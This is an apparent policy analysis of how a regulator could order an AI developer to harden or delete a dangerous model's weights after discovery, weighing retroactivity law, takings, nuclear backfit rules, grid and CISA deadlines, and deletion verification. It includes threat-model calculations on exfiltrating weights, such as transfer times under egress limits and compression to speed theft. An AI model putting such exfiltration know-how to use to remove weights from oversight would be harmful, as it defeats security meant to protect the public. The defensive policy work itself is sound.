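A duty to find out and report what happened between February and September concerns past events, but the developer would break the law only by failing to carry it out after 1 October. Congress created a duty of this kind in December 2019, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to collect reports from every company that had manufactured PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in any year since 2011. Making the chemicals had been legal, and the reporting duty did not change that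 retroactively. Such a duty can cover only what a company still has or can reasonably find out. If the developer deleted its March access records in June, as its normal schedule allowed, a fine in October for not having them would punish a deletion that was lawful at the time.

If no law required more than SL2 during the 212 days the weights were held at that level, a fine for each of those days would be retroactive in the strict sense. The developer can do nothing in October to avoid it.

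### What American courts ask

The leading American case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had sued her former employer over sexual harassment by a co-worker. While her appeal was pending, Congress gave victims of employment discrimination a new right to damages. The Supreme Court refused to apply it to the earlier harassment. Under *Landgraf*, a court first asks whether Congress said how far back the law reaches. If Congress did not, the court asks "whether the new provision attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". If it does, the court presumes that Congress did not mean the law to apply to those events.

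This is a rule for reading unclear statutes, so Congress can override it by writing clearly. It also doesn't apply to many laws that upset people's plans. The Court's example was a ban on gambling, which hurts someone who has already started building a casino but applies only to future gambling.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012) shows how to tell whether a law burdens present or past conduct. Vartelas, a permanent resident of the United States, pleaded guilty to a counterfeiting conspiracy in 1994. A 1996 law made residents with such convictions liable to removal when they returned from a trip abroad, and an immigration officer applied it to him in 2003 after he spent a week in Greece. The government argued that the law regulated his return, which came after 1996. The Court called this argument disingenuous, because the reason for the burden was the old conviction. It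 distinguished an earlier case in which a new law was applied to a man who had stayed in the country illegally. That law reached him because he chose to stay on, and not because of "a past act that he is helpless to undo". The Court also treated bans on gun ownership by convicted felons as forward-looking, since they address the danger of an armed felon today.

An order to harden the weights resembles the case of the man who stayed. The developer cannot undo the training run, but keeping the file is a continuing choice. The order also addresses a future danger, a theft after 1 October. Three justices dissented in *Vartelas* because they thought a court should look only at the act the statute regulates, which in that case was the return trip. The order would pass their test too, as would an order to delete the weights, because both concern a file the developer still holds.

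A badly drafted law might bar any developer that had ever kept a dangerous model under SL2 from selling its next model. The sale would come after the law, as Vartelas's flight did, but the reason for the ban would be the storage in spring. A court would presume that the law did not cover storage before 1 October unless Congress had clearly said that it did.

### The constitutional limits on punishing the past

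A retroactive law can be unconstitutional even if its wording is clear. The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which include laws that make an act criminal after someone has done it or increase the punishment for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation* (2026), courts apply this ban only to penal laws, but they look at what a law does, not at its label. Congress could not make it a crime in October to have used SL2 in March. Courts are less certain to strike down a retroactive civil fine, because they have upheld some retroactive civil penalties, including some that exceeded the damage done.

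Civil laws must also satisfy due process, which mainly rules out arbitrary legislation. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), coal companies challenged a law that made them pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law existed. The Supreme Court upheld the law as a rational way to pass the cost of the disease to the companies that had profited from the work, and said that upsetting settled expectations does not by itself make a law invalid. But it also said it would hesitate to approve retroactive liability on grounds of deterrence or blame, which are the natural grounds for fining a developer over its storage in spring. A later law cannot deter past conduct, and a developer that followed the rules of the time is hard to blame.

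Courts also consider how far back a law reaches. The Congressional Research Service finds that statutes reaching back only a year or two seldom raise serious constitutional concerns, but the Supreme Court has struck down a tax on a transaction that was 12 years old. The exposure window in the example opened only eight months before the law passed. A court could therefore uphold a modest civil charge, such as one to pay for an investigation, even though it might strike down a punitive fine.

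The coal industry also produced the main modern case on the other side. Eastern Enterprises stopped mining coal in 1965. In 1992 Congress made it pay premiums for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it before then. The U.S. Supreme Court (1998) struck down that liability in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the law took Eastern's property without compensation. Justice Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, thought it violated due process. The four dissenters would have upheld the law.

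Eastern had been out of coal mining for 27 years when Congress acted. The example developer still has the model and may be selling access to it, so the case gives the developer little help against an order to harden its security. The case is more useful for distinguishing that order from an order to delete the weights. Five justices, Kennedy and the four dissenters, rejected the view that an obligation to pay money is a taking of property. Justice Breyer wrote for the dissenters that the Takings Clause traditionally protects a specific interest in physical or intellectual property. Deleting the weights would destroy a specific piece of property, while hardening would cost the developer money but leave it with its model.

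### Would the government have to pay for deleted weights?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes direct condemnation, in which the government sets out to acquire property and accepts that it owes compensation, from cases in which an owner claims that a regulation amounts to a taking. In the second kind of case, the government may owe nothing. A deletion order would probably lead to the second kind, because the government would not acquire the weights.

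Weights that a company keeps secret are probably property under the Takings Clause. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause protects trade secrets, in that case pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the government. To decide whether a regulation takes property, courts usually weigh its economic impact, its interference with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. This is the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case about a proposed office tower over Grand Central Terminal.

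The developer has a strong case on economic impact, since the model would lose its entire value even if the company kept the code and data to train another. The question of expectations is closer. In *Monsanto*, the company lost its claim for data it submitted after a statute gave notice that the agency might use or disclose them, but won on data it submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. A developer that trained a model after publishing a policy of deleting inadequately protected weights could hardly claim that a deletion requirement was unexpected. But few developers ever published such a policy, and the best-known one is no longer in force. The Court also said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of personal property, as opposed to land, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is sale or manufacture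 for sale.

The character of the order favours the regulator, as *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) shows. In the 1920s Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars near apple orchards because the trees carried a fungus that was harmless to the cedars but ruined apples. The owners could keep the timber but got nothing for the loss of the living trees. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that the state had to let one kind of property or the other suffer and could choose to save the more valuable.

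The developer would answer that weights, unlike a cedar's spores, can be contained. If keeping the weights on an isolated machine would be almost as safe as destroying them, destruction looks excessive, and a court weighing the character of the order could agree. The argument is weaker if the developer cannot provide such a machine.

A developer that won a takings claim might still lose the weights, because the usual remedy for a taking is compensation. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), courts have had little reason to block a taking in advance when the owner can sue for payment later. The court would then decide who bears the cost of the deletion, which may be several hundred million dollars. The two sides would also dispute the amount, since a model is worth much less if no one may lawfully run it than if its owner may sell access to it.

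### The European rules

EU law draws a similar distinction in different terms. A measure has true retroactivity if it takes effect from a date before its publication and so changes the law for situations that were already complete. The EU's Court of Justice said in *Racke* (1979) that legal certainty generally rules this out, except where the measure's purpose demands it and the measure duly respects the legitimate expectations of those concerned. Apparent retroactivity means that a new rule applies at once to the future effects of a situation that arose under the old one, and it is much easier to justify. An order in October to harden or delete weights trained in February would have apparent retroactivity.

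The developer could still plead legitimate expectations, but it would generally need precise and unconditional assurances from an authority that the rules would not change. The Court also does not protect a business that could have foreseen the change. The AI Act's requirement of "adequate" protection is not an assurance that SL2 will always be enough. A developer with an older model would have a better argument if the EU brought forward its deadline of 2 August 2027, because it could say it had planned around a date fixed in law.

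Even that argument might fail. In *Plantanol* (2009), a German company had relied on a biofuel tax exemption that was due to last until the end of 2009, but Germany withdrew most of it from 2007. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not in principle forbid this, and left the national court to decide whether a prudent business could have foreseen the change.

European law is stricter than American law about retroactive fines. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars retroactive criminal penalties, and the Court of Justice has applied the same principle to the Commission's competition fines on companies. The AI Act already raises this problem without any new statute. If the example takes place in 2026, the developer owed adequate protection throughout the 212-day exposure window, but the Commission could not fine anyone for the first 182 days, until 2 August. This is close to *Landgraf*,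 where the harassment was already illegal and only the damages were new. A fine for only the last 30 days would be easier to defend, provided the Commission could show that SL2 was inadequate before anyone knew what the model could do.

Under *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Commission can demand existing documents and facts from a company, but not answers that amount to admitting an infringement. A European duty to hand over access records would therefore be legally safer than a duty to state that past security was inadequate. American law gives companies less protection, because only individuals can invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

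The closest European case on deletion is *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), in which the Scottish authorities had ordered two farms to destroy stocks of turbot and salmon after outbreaks of contagious disease. The Court of Justice held that the right to property did not entitle the farms to compensation, partly because the measures were urgent and the farms could go on operating afterwards. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009, now requires fair compensation for anyone deprived of possessions in the public interest. A developer ordered to delete weights would rely on that requirement and on the principle of proportionality, under which an authority must choose the least onerous measure that achieves its aim. Hardening security is less onerous than deletion whenever it can be done in time.

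### The nuclear backfit rule

These doctrines limit what a legislature may do, but they offer little guidance on when or how a regulator should raise a standard for something that already exists. Nuclear regulators have had to work this out in detail, because reactors run for decades while knowledge of their dangers grows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls such a change a backfit.

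*Backfitting*, in the eCFR (the federal government's online code of regulations), defines a backfit as a change to a nuclear plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended NRC regulation, or from a new staff interpretation of an existing one, after the plant has its licence or another specified approval. Including interpretations is important because an agency could otherwise raise a standard without changing its wording. AI law leaves plenty of room for this because it uses terms such as "adequate".

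Normally, the NRC can order a backfit only after analysing it and finding that it would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of the common defence and security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for the plant. The NRC can consider the cost of shutting the plant down, the risks of making it more complex, and whether the measure is interim or final. It must also consider how to schedule the work around other regulatory demands on the plant.

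The NRC needs only a documented explanation, not a cost-benefit analysis, in three cases: when a change brings a plant into compliance with its licence, NRC rules or its own written commitments; when a change is necessary for "adequate protection"; and when a decision defines or redefines what adequate protection is. If protection is inadequate, the NRC must order the change. In an emergency, it can act first and write the explanation afterwards.

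The NRC's 1985 version of the rule left unclear whether the agency could consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court threw the rule out, holding that the NRC could consider cost only for improvements beyond adequate protection. The 1988 version follows that division. A plant owner with two ways to reach adequate protection can still ordinarily choose between them, and if the NRC must prescribe one, it may consider cost in doing so.

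The NRC asks plants about the past under a separate rule. According to its guidance, the rule requires plants to respond to requests for information, whether the requests concern one plant or many. The agency can therefore gather the facts it needs before deciding whether to order anything. An AI regulator could do the same, requesting access records on 2 September and issuing a hardening order as soon as the facts supported one.

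The backfit rule is stable for now but may change soon. Its last amendment, in the Federal Register's *Miscellaneous Corrections* (2024), fixed a typographical error. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules under an executive order on modernising the agency. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), one aim is to update how the NRC sets new requirements for existing facilities, which appears to mean the backfit process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for what seems to be the same rule. It also gives January 2027 as the expected date for the final version of a separate proposal, which would replace detailed security instructions with what the NRC (2026) calls a performance-based framework.

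### The security orders after September 2001

The NRC's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the best precedent for a sudden change in a security standard. Nuclear plants must be able to defend themselves against a "design basis threat", which describes the numbers, weapons and skills of the attackers they should expect. The classes of attacker in RAND's security levels serve the same purpose. After 11 September, the NRC changed its view of who might attack the plants, though the plants themselves had not changed.

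On 25 February 2002 the NRC sent orders to every operating US nuclear power plant. They took effect immediately and required interim measures, most of which the agency kept secret, by 31 August. One section required plants to prepare for losing large areas of the site to explosions or fire. In April 2003 further orders revised the design basis threat. The plants had a year to submit new security plans and 18 months to put them into practice. The NRC wrote the revised threat into its regulations in 2007, using the exception for redefining adequate protection, and added wider security requirements in 2009.

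The NRC introduced interim measures first, then the full standard, and finally the permanent rule. It did not fine the plants for having prepared for weaker attackers before 2001, and did not need to, because none of its orders depended on showing that anyone had been at fault.

The comparison with AI weights is imperfect because a nuclear plant operates under a licence, and the Atomic Energy Act makes the terms of every licence subject to later change. An owner accepts that condition before building the plant. In the United States an AI developer needs no licence to train or store a model, so no agency has a similar power to impose new terms. Congress or a state would have to create that power first, and a developer that had already trained its model could truthfully say it never agreed to the condition.

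### Applying the backfit tests to the example

An AI version of the rule would let the regulator order hardening to SL3 as a matter of compliance, without proving that the benefits exceeded the costs, if the developer had promised SL3 in its published framework for a model this dangerous. If the developer had promised nothing, the regulator could instead decide that SL2 was not adequate protection for such a model. It would need good evidence of the danger, but could issue the order at once and explain it in full afterwards.

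The cost-benefit test would apply if the weights already had adequate protection and the regulator wanted more. Illustrative figures show how differently it treats hardening and deletion. Suppose that hardening costs $60 million, including lost sales, and lowers the chance of a theft over the next year from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Hardening is worth ordering if a theft would cause more than $2 billion of harm ($60 million divided by 0.03). Suppose also that the model is worth $500 million. Deleting it would cost $440 million more than hardening and remove only the remaining 1 per cent chance of theft, so the extra cost is justified only if a theft would cause more than $44 billion of harm.

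A catastrophe could cost more than that, so the test does not rule out deletion. But the regulator has to compare deletion with the best available alternative rather than with leaving the weights where they are. If hardening would take too long or might not work, there is less difference between that alternative and leaving the weights alone. Neither order reduces the risk from a copy that someone made in the spring, so the regulator cannot count reducing that risk as a benefit of either.

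Deletion is also harder to justify under the adequate-protection exception. Protection must be adequate whatever it costs, but the owner ordinarily chooses how to achieve it and may take cost into account. A regulator that insisted on deletion when the weights could be kept on an isolated machine would be imposing the most expensive method on the developer.

### The developer's best argument and the regulator's reply

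The developer would do better to argue that the government is making it pay for a danger that comes from criminals than to spend much effort on retroactivity. It can say that it built a lawful product and that the model harms nobody while it sits on a disk. The authorities could have set a security standard before training began, when the developer could have planned for it or decided not to train the model. Instead, the government is changing the terms after the developer has spent the money. On this view, if the public wants the model gone, it should buy it. This is a serious argument about fairness, close to the one that persuaded the plurality in *Eastern Enterprises*.

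If this argument ruled out a duty to harden security, it would also excuse banks from paying for vaults and pharmacies from paying for locked cabinets, since the danger there also comes from thieves. The developer chose to create the weights, earns money from them, and knows more than anyone else about what they can do. It can end the duty at any time by deleting them.

The regulator can best answer objections to deletion by not ordering it outright. It can turn Anthropic's withdrawn rule into an order with a deadline, under which the developer must delete the weights only if it can neither isolate them nor protect them properly in time. A court is then less likely to find the order disproportionate or treat it as a taking, because the developer loses its model only after failing to protect it. A competent developer must be able to meet the deadline, because an impossible one would amount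 to a deletion order.

A government could also offer to hold the weights in one of its own secure facilities. That would preserve the developer's property, but requiring it could give the developer a clearer claim to compensation than requiring destruction would. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a requirement that growers set aside part of their raisin crop for the government, the Supreme Court held that physically appropriating someone's goods is a taking in itself, with no balancing of factors. The government would avoid that claim by making custody voluntary, and a developer whose only other choice was deletion would have good reason to agree.

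## How quickly can the weights be secured, and what deadline is reasonable?

A regulator needs to know how long each security measure takes before it can set a deadline that a competent developer can meet. A developer can disconnect a server in an afternoon, but needs weeks or months to change how its engineers work with the weights, and years to build a facility that could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Most of the quick measures restrict use of the model, while most of the slow ones let people go on using it safely. A law can therefore require the developer to put the weights out of reach within days and allow it months to bring them back into service.

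Developers rarely publish how long security measures took to implement, so the lead times here are estimates based on what each measure involves. In the example, the model needs SL3, one level above its protection on 1 September.

### The first week

Under ordinary commercial security, many engineers and the automated programs that test and deploy the model may be able to read the weight files. On the first day, the developer can cancel all those permissions and issue new ones to a few named people. This locks out a thief who has been using an employee's stolen login, and any employee who had access without needing it. However, an intruder who controls the permission system itself can regain access by issuing new permissions.

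Finding every copy takes longer. A model that customers use is stored on many groups of servers. There may also be backups, compressed versions, fine-tuned variants and checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. A late checkpoint is nearly as dangerous as the finished model. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for an American security programme, lists extra, less secure copies among the ways to bypass a security system. The developer can search its storage for files of the right size and for digital fingerprints of the weights. But a fingerprint stops matching once someone has compressed or fine-tuned the file, so the developer also has to trace which programs read the originals and what they wrote. A company with good records might need a few days to find everything.

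Deleting spare copies of the weights leaves a thief fewer places to try. Suppose there are 40 copies, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given month. The chance that at least one is stolen that month is about 3.9 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if there are only two copies. In practice the risks are not independent, because an intruder in the main network may reach most of the copies at once, but deletion still removes forgotten backups that nobody was guarding. The developer should save each server's access records before wiping it, since they may be the only evidence of an earlier theft.

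The developer can then take the remaining copies off the network. It encrypts the file, puts it on offline drives, locks the drives up in two places and divides the key among several people so that no one person can open the file. At a gigabyte a second, encrypting 2 terabytes takes about 33 minutes. Hackers can no longer reach the weights remotely. A burglar could still take the drives, and a group of insiders could combine their parts of the key, but both are much harder than copying a file from a server.

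Nobody can use the model while its weights are encrypted. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. To keep the model running, the developer would need an isolated network with its own AI chips, which Anthropic's withdrawn policy named as an interim measure. A company that has already prepared such a network can move the model there within days. Otherwise it has to find the machines, cut their outside connections and set up a safe way to install software on them, which probably takes weeks. A developer can therefore probably protect an unused file better in the first week than it could protect a running model after a year of work.

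### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a real hardening programme. It describes more than 100 new security controls that the company put in place in May 2025, covering staff laptops, offices, cloud systems, suppliers and the software that builds other software. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work in security or closely related jobs, and reported that 5.2 per cent did.

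One control is two-party approval. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, write down a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This stops a criminal who has stolen one employee's account or a disgruntled employee acting alone, but not two colluding employees or an intruder who breaks the approval system. The software is not especially hard to write, but it takes longer to find every program and person that has been reading the weights without approval and give each a new way to work.

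Anthropic also restricted staff machines to programs approved in advance, a control called allowlisting. Ordinary antivirus software instead looks for programs it recognises as harmful. Allowlisting is useful against criminals who trick an employee into opening an infected file. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with its monitoring software, stops less sophisticated malware. Engineers install new tools all the time, so a company that switches allowlisting on overnight will stop much of its own work. It needs some weeks beforehand to learn which programs people use.

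A third group of controls covers changes to code. Engineers have to sign changes cryptographically, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews. Without such rules, an attacker who can't read the weights might still alter a program that has access to them.

Anthropic's adoption of its ASL-3 standard gives some idea of how long securing the weights takes. The company first published the standard in September 2023. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, it decided to apply the standard to its next leading model as a precaution, and it did so on 22 May. This last stage took less than three months, but the company had known the goal for 20 months and outside auditors had already reviewed an early design. A 90-day deadline looks feasible if the developer has already prepared, and optimistic otherwise.

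Even then, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary, and the first next step it listed was to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them. A company can truthfully report that it requires two-party approval while some old programs still read the weights without it.

### The egress sum

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave, which slows theft because the weights are so large. RAND notes that frontier models run to terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. The example model fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish in one evening after the staff leave. If only 50 gigabytes a day can leave, the same copy takes 40 days.

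A thief who is already inside can shorten that time by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of the developer's eight halves the file, usually with a modest loss of quality, and cuts the time to 20 days. The limit must be below about 11 gigabytes a day for a compressed copy to take longer than the 90-day interim period.

The limit gains time, which helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. If the security team catches it after a week at 50 gigabytes a day, the thief has 350 gigabytes, which is at most about a third of a compressed model and far short of a working one. If nobody notices, the thief can keep copying until the file is complete. Making that take a year would require a limit of about 5.5 gigabytes a day for the full file, or half that for the compressed one. The developer therefore needs alarms for unusual traffic as well as the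 limit.

The developer also has to know every route by which data leaves its systems. Anthropic reports that building its limits on outbound data forced it to learn how data was flowing out, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A rough limit on the main connections might take a few weeks, while one that also covers backups, links between data centres and cloud storage could take months. Network limits don't prevent physical theft, such as someone carrying a drive out of the building.

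Heavy use of the model can make the bandwidth limit useless. At roughly four bytes per token of text, 50 gigabytes a day allows about 12.5 billion tokens of answers. If customers need a trillion tokens a day, the answers alone come to 4 terabytes, and a limit high enough to allow this would also let the whole model out in half a day. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a bandwidth limit assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and says that developers otherwise need other controls. It suggests sending out less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

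An intruder who takes over the network equipment can remove the limit if it is set in the equipment's software. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the attack. Installing such hardware takes more work than changing a setting, which is one reason SL4 takes longer than SL3.

### What takes years

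The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies to the top level of RAND's scale. It assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. This first version covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead and that, according to the draft, "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

Securing the building is one such measure. The rooms that hold the systems need walls, floors and ceilings without gaps, shielding to contain the radio signals that computers give off, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. These requirements come from rules for American intelligence facilities. They protect against burglars and against spies outside who try to read a computer's activity from its radio signals.

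Securing AI chips takes years because their security features must be designed in before manufacturing starts. The standard calls for chips that keep the weights secret even from the computer that hosts them, and that resist attacks by someone with physical access. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks.

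Staff are the third long-term problem, because at this level the attacker may recruit or plant an employee. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present. A private employer can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough.

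The group behind the standard hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Those six months come after years of construction, so an unprepared developer could not meet a law that required SL5 within six months. Official guidance is also still at an early stage. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the American standards agency NIST was taking comments on a draft about AI data centres until 25 September 2026.

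A model found to be dangerous after training is easier to secure in one respect, because the secure site needs to be large enough only to store and run it, not to train it. Nevo proposes that the US government build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch, and that could serve as "emergency" secure facilities for models found to be critical after training. Full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. If a pilot site existed, a developer whose model turned out to need SL5 could move it there in weeks. Until one exists, a regulator can realistically ask only that the developer keep such a model offline.

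### How fast other regulators expect action

Model weights can come to need stronger security even though the weights themselves have not changed. The rules for the North American power grid deal with an almost identical problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid's control computers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those that apply in the United States. The standards sort the computers by how much harm their failure or misuse could do. A substation's computers can move into a higher category although nobody has touched them, for example because a company has built or retired a power line elsewhere and the substation now matters more.

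Under the rules in force, restated in NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024), the owner has 12 months to comply after such an unplanned change, or 24 months if it has never had a system in the higher categories before. When a system moves from medium to high impact, the 12 months apply only to requirements that did not already cover it. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards in March. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), they take effect in 2028. NERC's plan for them keeps the same periods.

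An owner gets no such allowance for a planned change. If it modernises a substation and installs equipment in a higher category, the equipment must comply from the day it enters service. An AI law could copy this distinction. A developer that trains a model further to make it better at biology has planned the change, and should have the stronger security ready before the training starts. One that finds a surprising ability in a finished model needs some time to put that security in place.

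CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, allows much less time for software flaws. CISA (2026) issued a directive to federal agencies on 10 June. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* lists its four risk factors: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four, and two weeks or two months for lower-risk flaws. CyberScoop reports that for the worst flaws, agencies must also carry out a "forensic triage" to check whether someone has already broken in. The agencies had 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines.

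The three-day and 12-month limits differ partly because the owners have different work to do. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a lawyers' briefing, calls three days "extremely aggressive" and points out that the directive assumes a patch or other remedy already exists. A grid operator, by contrast, may have to buy equipment, secure rooms and train staff. The speed of attacks also affects the deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA connected its directive to AI, which finds more flaws and shortens the time before attackers use them.

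The cases also differ in whether the owner can switch the system off. Nobody can shut down a substation for a year while its owner improves the locks, so the grid rules have to tolerate a period of weak protection. An AI developer can usually take a model offline and lose only money. The deadline for isolating the weights should therefore be close to CISA's three days, since the developer can act immediately and delay may do permanent harm. Building a secure system for running the model is more like the grid operator's work, or like the interim measures at nuclear plants in 2002, for which American regulators allowed about six months.

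### When the clock should start

A seven-day deadline means little if the developer decides when the seven days begin. Suppose a test gives a first worrying result on 12 August, the testers confirm the danger on 1 September, and the company's risk committee formally accepts their conclusion on 6 October. If the seven days begin with the committee's decision, the weights stay in ordinary storage 55 days longer than if they begin with the first result.

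Starting the deadline at the formal finding gives the company a reason to postpone the meeting where the finding is made. Starting it at the first suspicion is also a problem because tests produce many false alarms. If each one took a product off the market for weeks, testers would be under pressure not to write anything down. A confirmed test result is a better starting point because it has a date and a document, but a developer can avoid producing one by leaving the test unfinished. Some delay is honest, though. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and it was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 when it released the model under ASL-3.

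A law could combine two triggers. A first worrying result would require the developer to preserve its access records, stop making new copies and finish testing within 20 days. The main deadline would run from the day the tests confirmed the danger, or from the end of the 20 days if they had not ruled it out. In the example, the tests confirm the danger on 1 September, which is also when the 20 days end, and the committee's schedule does not affect the deadline.

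The grid rules show why the law also needs a schedule for testing. Owners have 12 months to comply after they identify a system's new category, but they only have to review their categories every 15 months. A substation that became critical the day after a review could therefore go unnoticed for 15 months and not have to comply for 27.

### One date or several, and who gets more time

If the only deadline is for full SL3 security, the developer could legally leave the weights where they were for the first 89 days. Separate deadlines for isolation and for hardening avoid this. Once the weights are safely offline, the public has little reason to hurry the developer, which will want its product back anyway. The hardening deadline matters mainly when the regulator lets the model keep running, perhaps because hospitals or security teams depend on it. That permission should cover only the users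 who need it and end on a fixed day.

Some developers will need more time through no fault of their own, for example because a supplier delivers equipment late. CISA tells agencies that have severe difficulty applying a patch to contact it, but NERC's draft of a later grid standard gives owners 24 months to adapt to a revised category, without the extra time allowed for an unplanned change. The regulator can readily extend the deadline for hardening as long as the weights are offline, because the delay then mainly hurts the developer. It should be very reluctant to extend the deadline for isolation.

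Copies held by cloud companies need the same deadlines, because a thief will target the least secure copy. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders and prior approval for access. A developer can impose such terms quickly only if its contract already allows it. The law could therefore require every hosting contract to include a right to inspect and a duty to list copies and delete them on demand. It should hold the developer responsible for a partner's copies, and should also let the regulator give orders directly to the partner, which controls the machines.

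### What follows a missed date

A deadline has little force if missing it has no consequence. CISA's 2021 directive on exploited flaws made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. That may be enough within a government, where agencies answer to the same president. A company, however, may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. If the example model earns $500,000 a day, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation is two days' income.

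Attaching the consequence to the weights works better. If the developer misses the hardening deadline, it must keep the weights offline and earns nothing from them. If it misses the isolation deadline, it must hand the weights to a secure facility that will take them, or delete them. The developer then risks deletion only if it fails to isolate the weights, which takes a week, and not if it fails to finish hardening, which is a difficult engineering project.

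Secure deletion takes more than ordinary file deletion, which marks the space as free but leaves the data there until something overwrites it. Overwriting works well on magnetic disks, but solid-state drives keep spare areas that it can miss, so the operator has to use the drive's own erase function or shred the drive. If the developer encrypted every copy from the start, it can destroy the key, which makes all the copies unreadable at once, including those in a partner's data centre. NIST accepts this method, called cryptographic erasure, in its guidance on wiping storage media. The method fails if anyone has kept the key or an unencrypted copy.

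An inspector can verify that particular drives have been wiped or destroyed by checking their serial numbers against the developer's list, reading samples from them and watching the shredding, but can't verify in the same way that the list was complete. The best evidence of that is an unbroken record of each copy since training, compared with storage bills, backup schedules and the partners' own lists. A company that ran SL2 security from February may not have such a record. A regulator can also require a senior executive to sign a statement that no other copies exist. Making the executive personally liable for a lie gives them a good reason to order another search.

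Before deleting the model, the developer should save a few thousand of its 2 trillion weights in a safe place. These are useless for running the model, but if a suspicious file appears online a year later, they would help investigators establish whether it came from the deleted model.

### Paper compliance

A short deadline is easier to defend if it applies only to controls that are simple to install and check. An inspector can see whether a drive has a network cable, for example, and can count the people who hold part of a key. A single deadline for every control causes problems whether it is short or long. Security engineers will object that a company with 30 days to install 100 controls will buy some products, write some policies and declare itself finished. If the company has two years instead, the weights remain exposed for two years.

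The harder controls need to be tested. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on the federal security catalogue, which includes regular exfiltration tests. A regulator could have outside experts put a 2-terabyte dummy file where the weights will be stored and try to extract it, first by hacking in and then with an ordinary employee's login. It could also ask for a list of every exception to each control, because exceptions are usually what make a control weaker in practice than on paper.

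A more difficult objection is that developers may avoid the tests most likely to reveal a danger, because they lose income while a model is offline. If the example model is offline from 8 September to 30 November, the developer loses 83 days of income, about $42 million at $500,000 a day. Regulators can reduce this disincentive by requiring tests on fixed dates and by letting the model return as soon as it passes the exfiltration test and an independent assessment, even if that is weeks early. A developer that has built an isolated network in advance could have its model back online in days. Some of the disincentive will remain, and a regulator has to accept it because the alternative is to leave a dangerous file on an ordinary server for three months.

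### A timetable for the example

With a seven-day limit for isolation, the weights spend 219 days in ordinary storage, 212 of them before the discovery. That is 27 per cent less than the 302 days if the developer left them there until 30 November. At the egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day, even a compressed copy would take 100 days to transfer out. The dates assume that the model requires SL3. If it needed SL4 or SL5, the steps up to 8 September would be the same, except that the drives would have stronger physical protection, and the model would stay offline until a suitable facility existed.

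| Date in 2026 | What the developer must have done | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August (first worrying result) | Preserved access records and stopped making new copies | The regulator can order both at once |
| 1 September (day 0) | Finished testing | The clock starts anyway |
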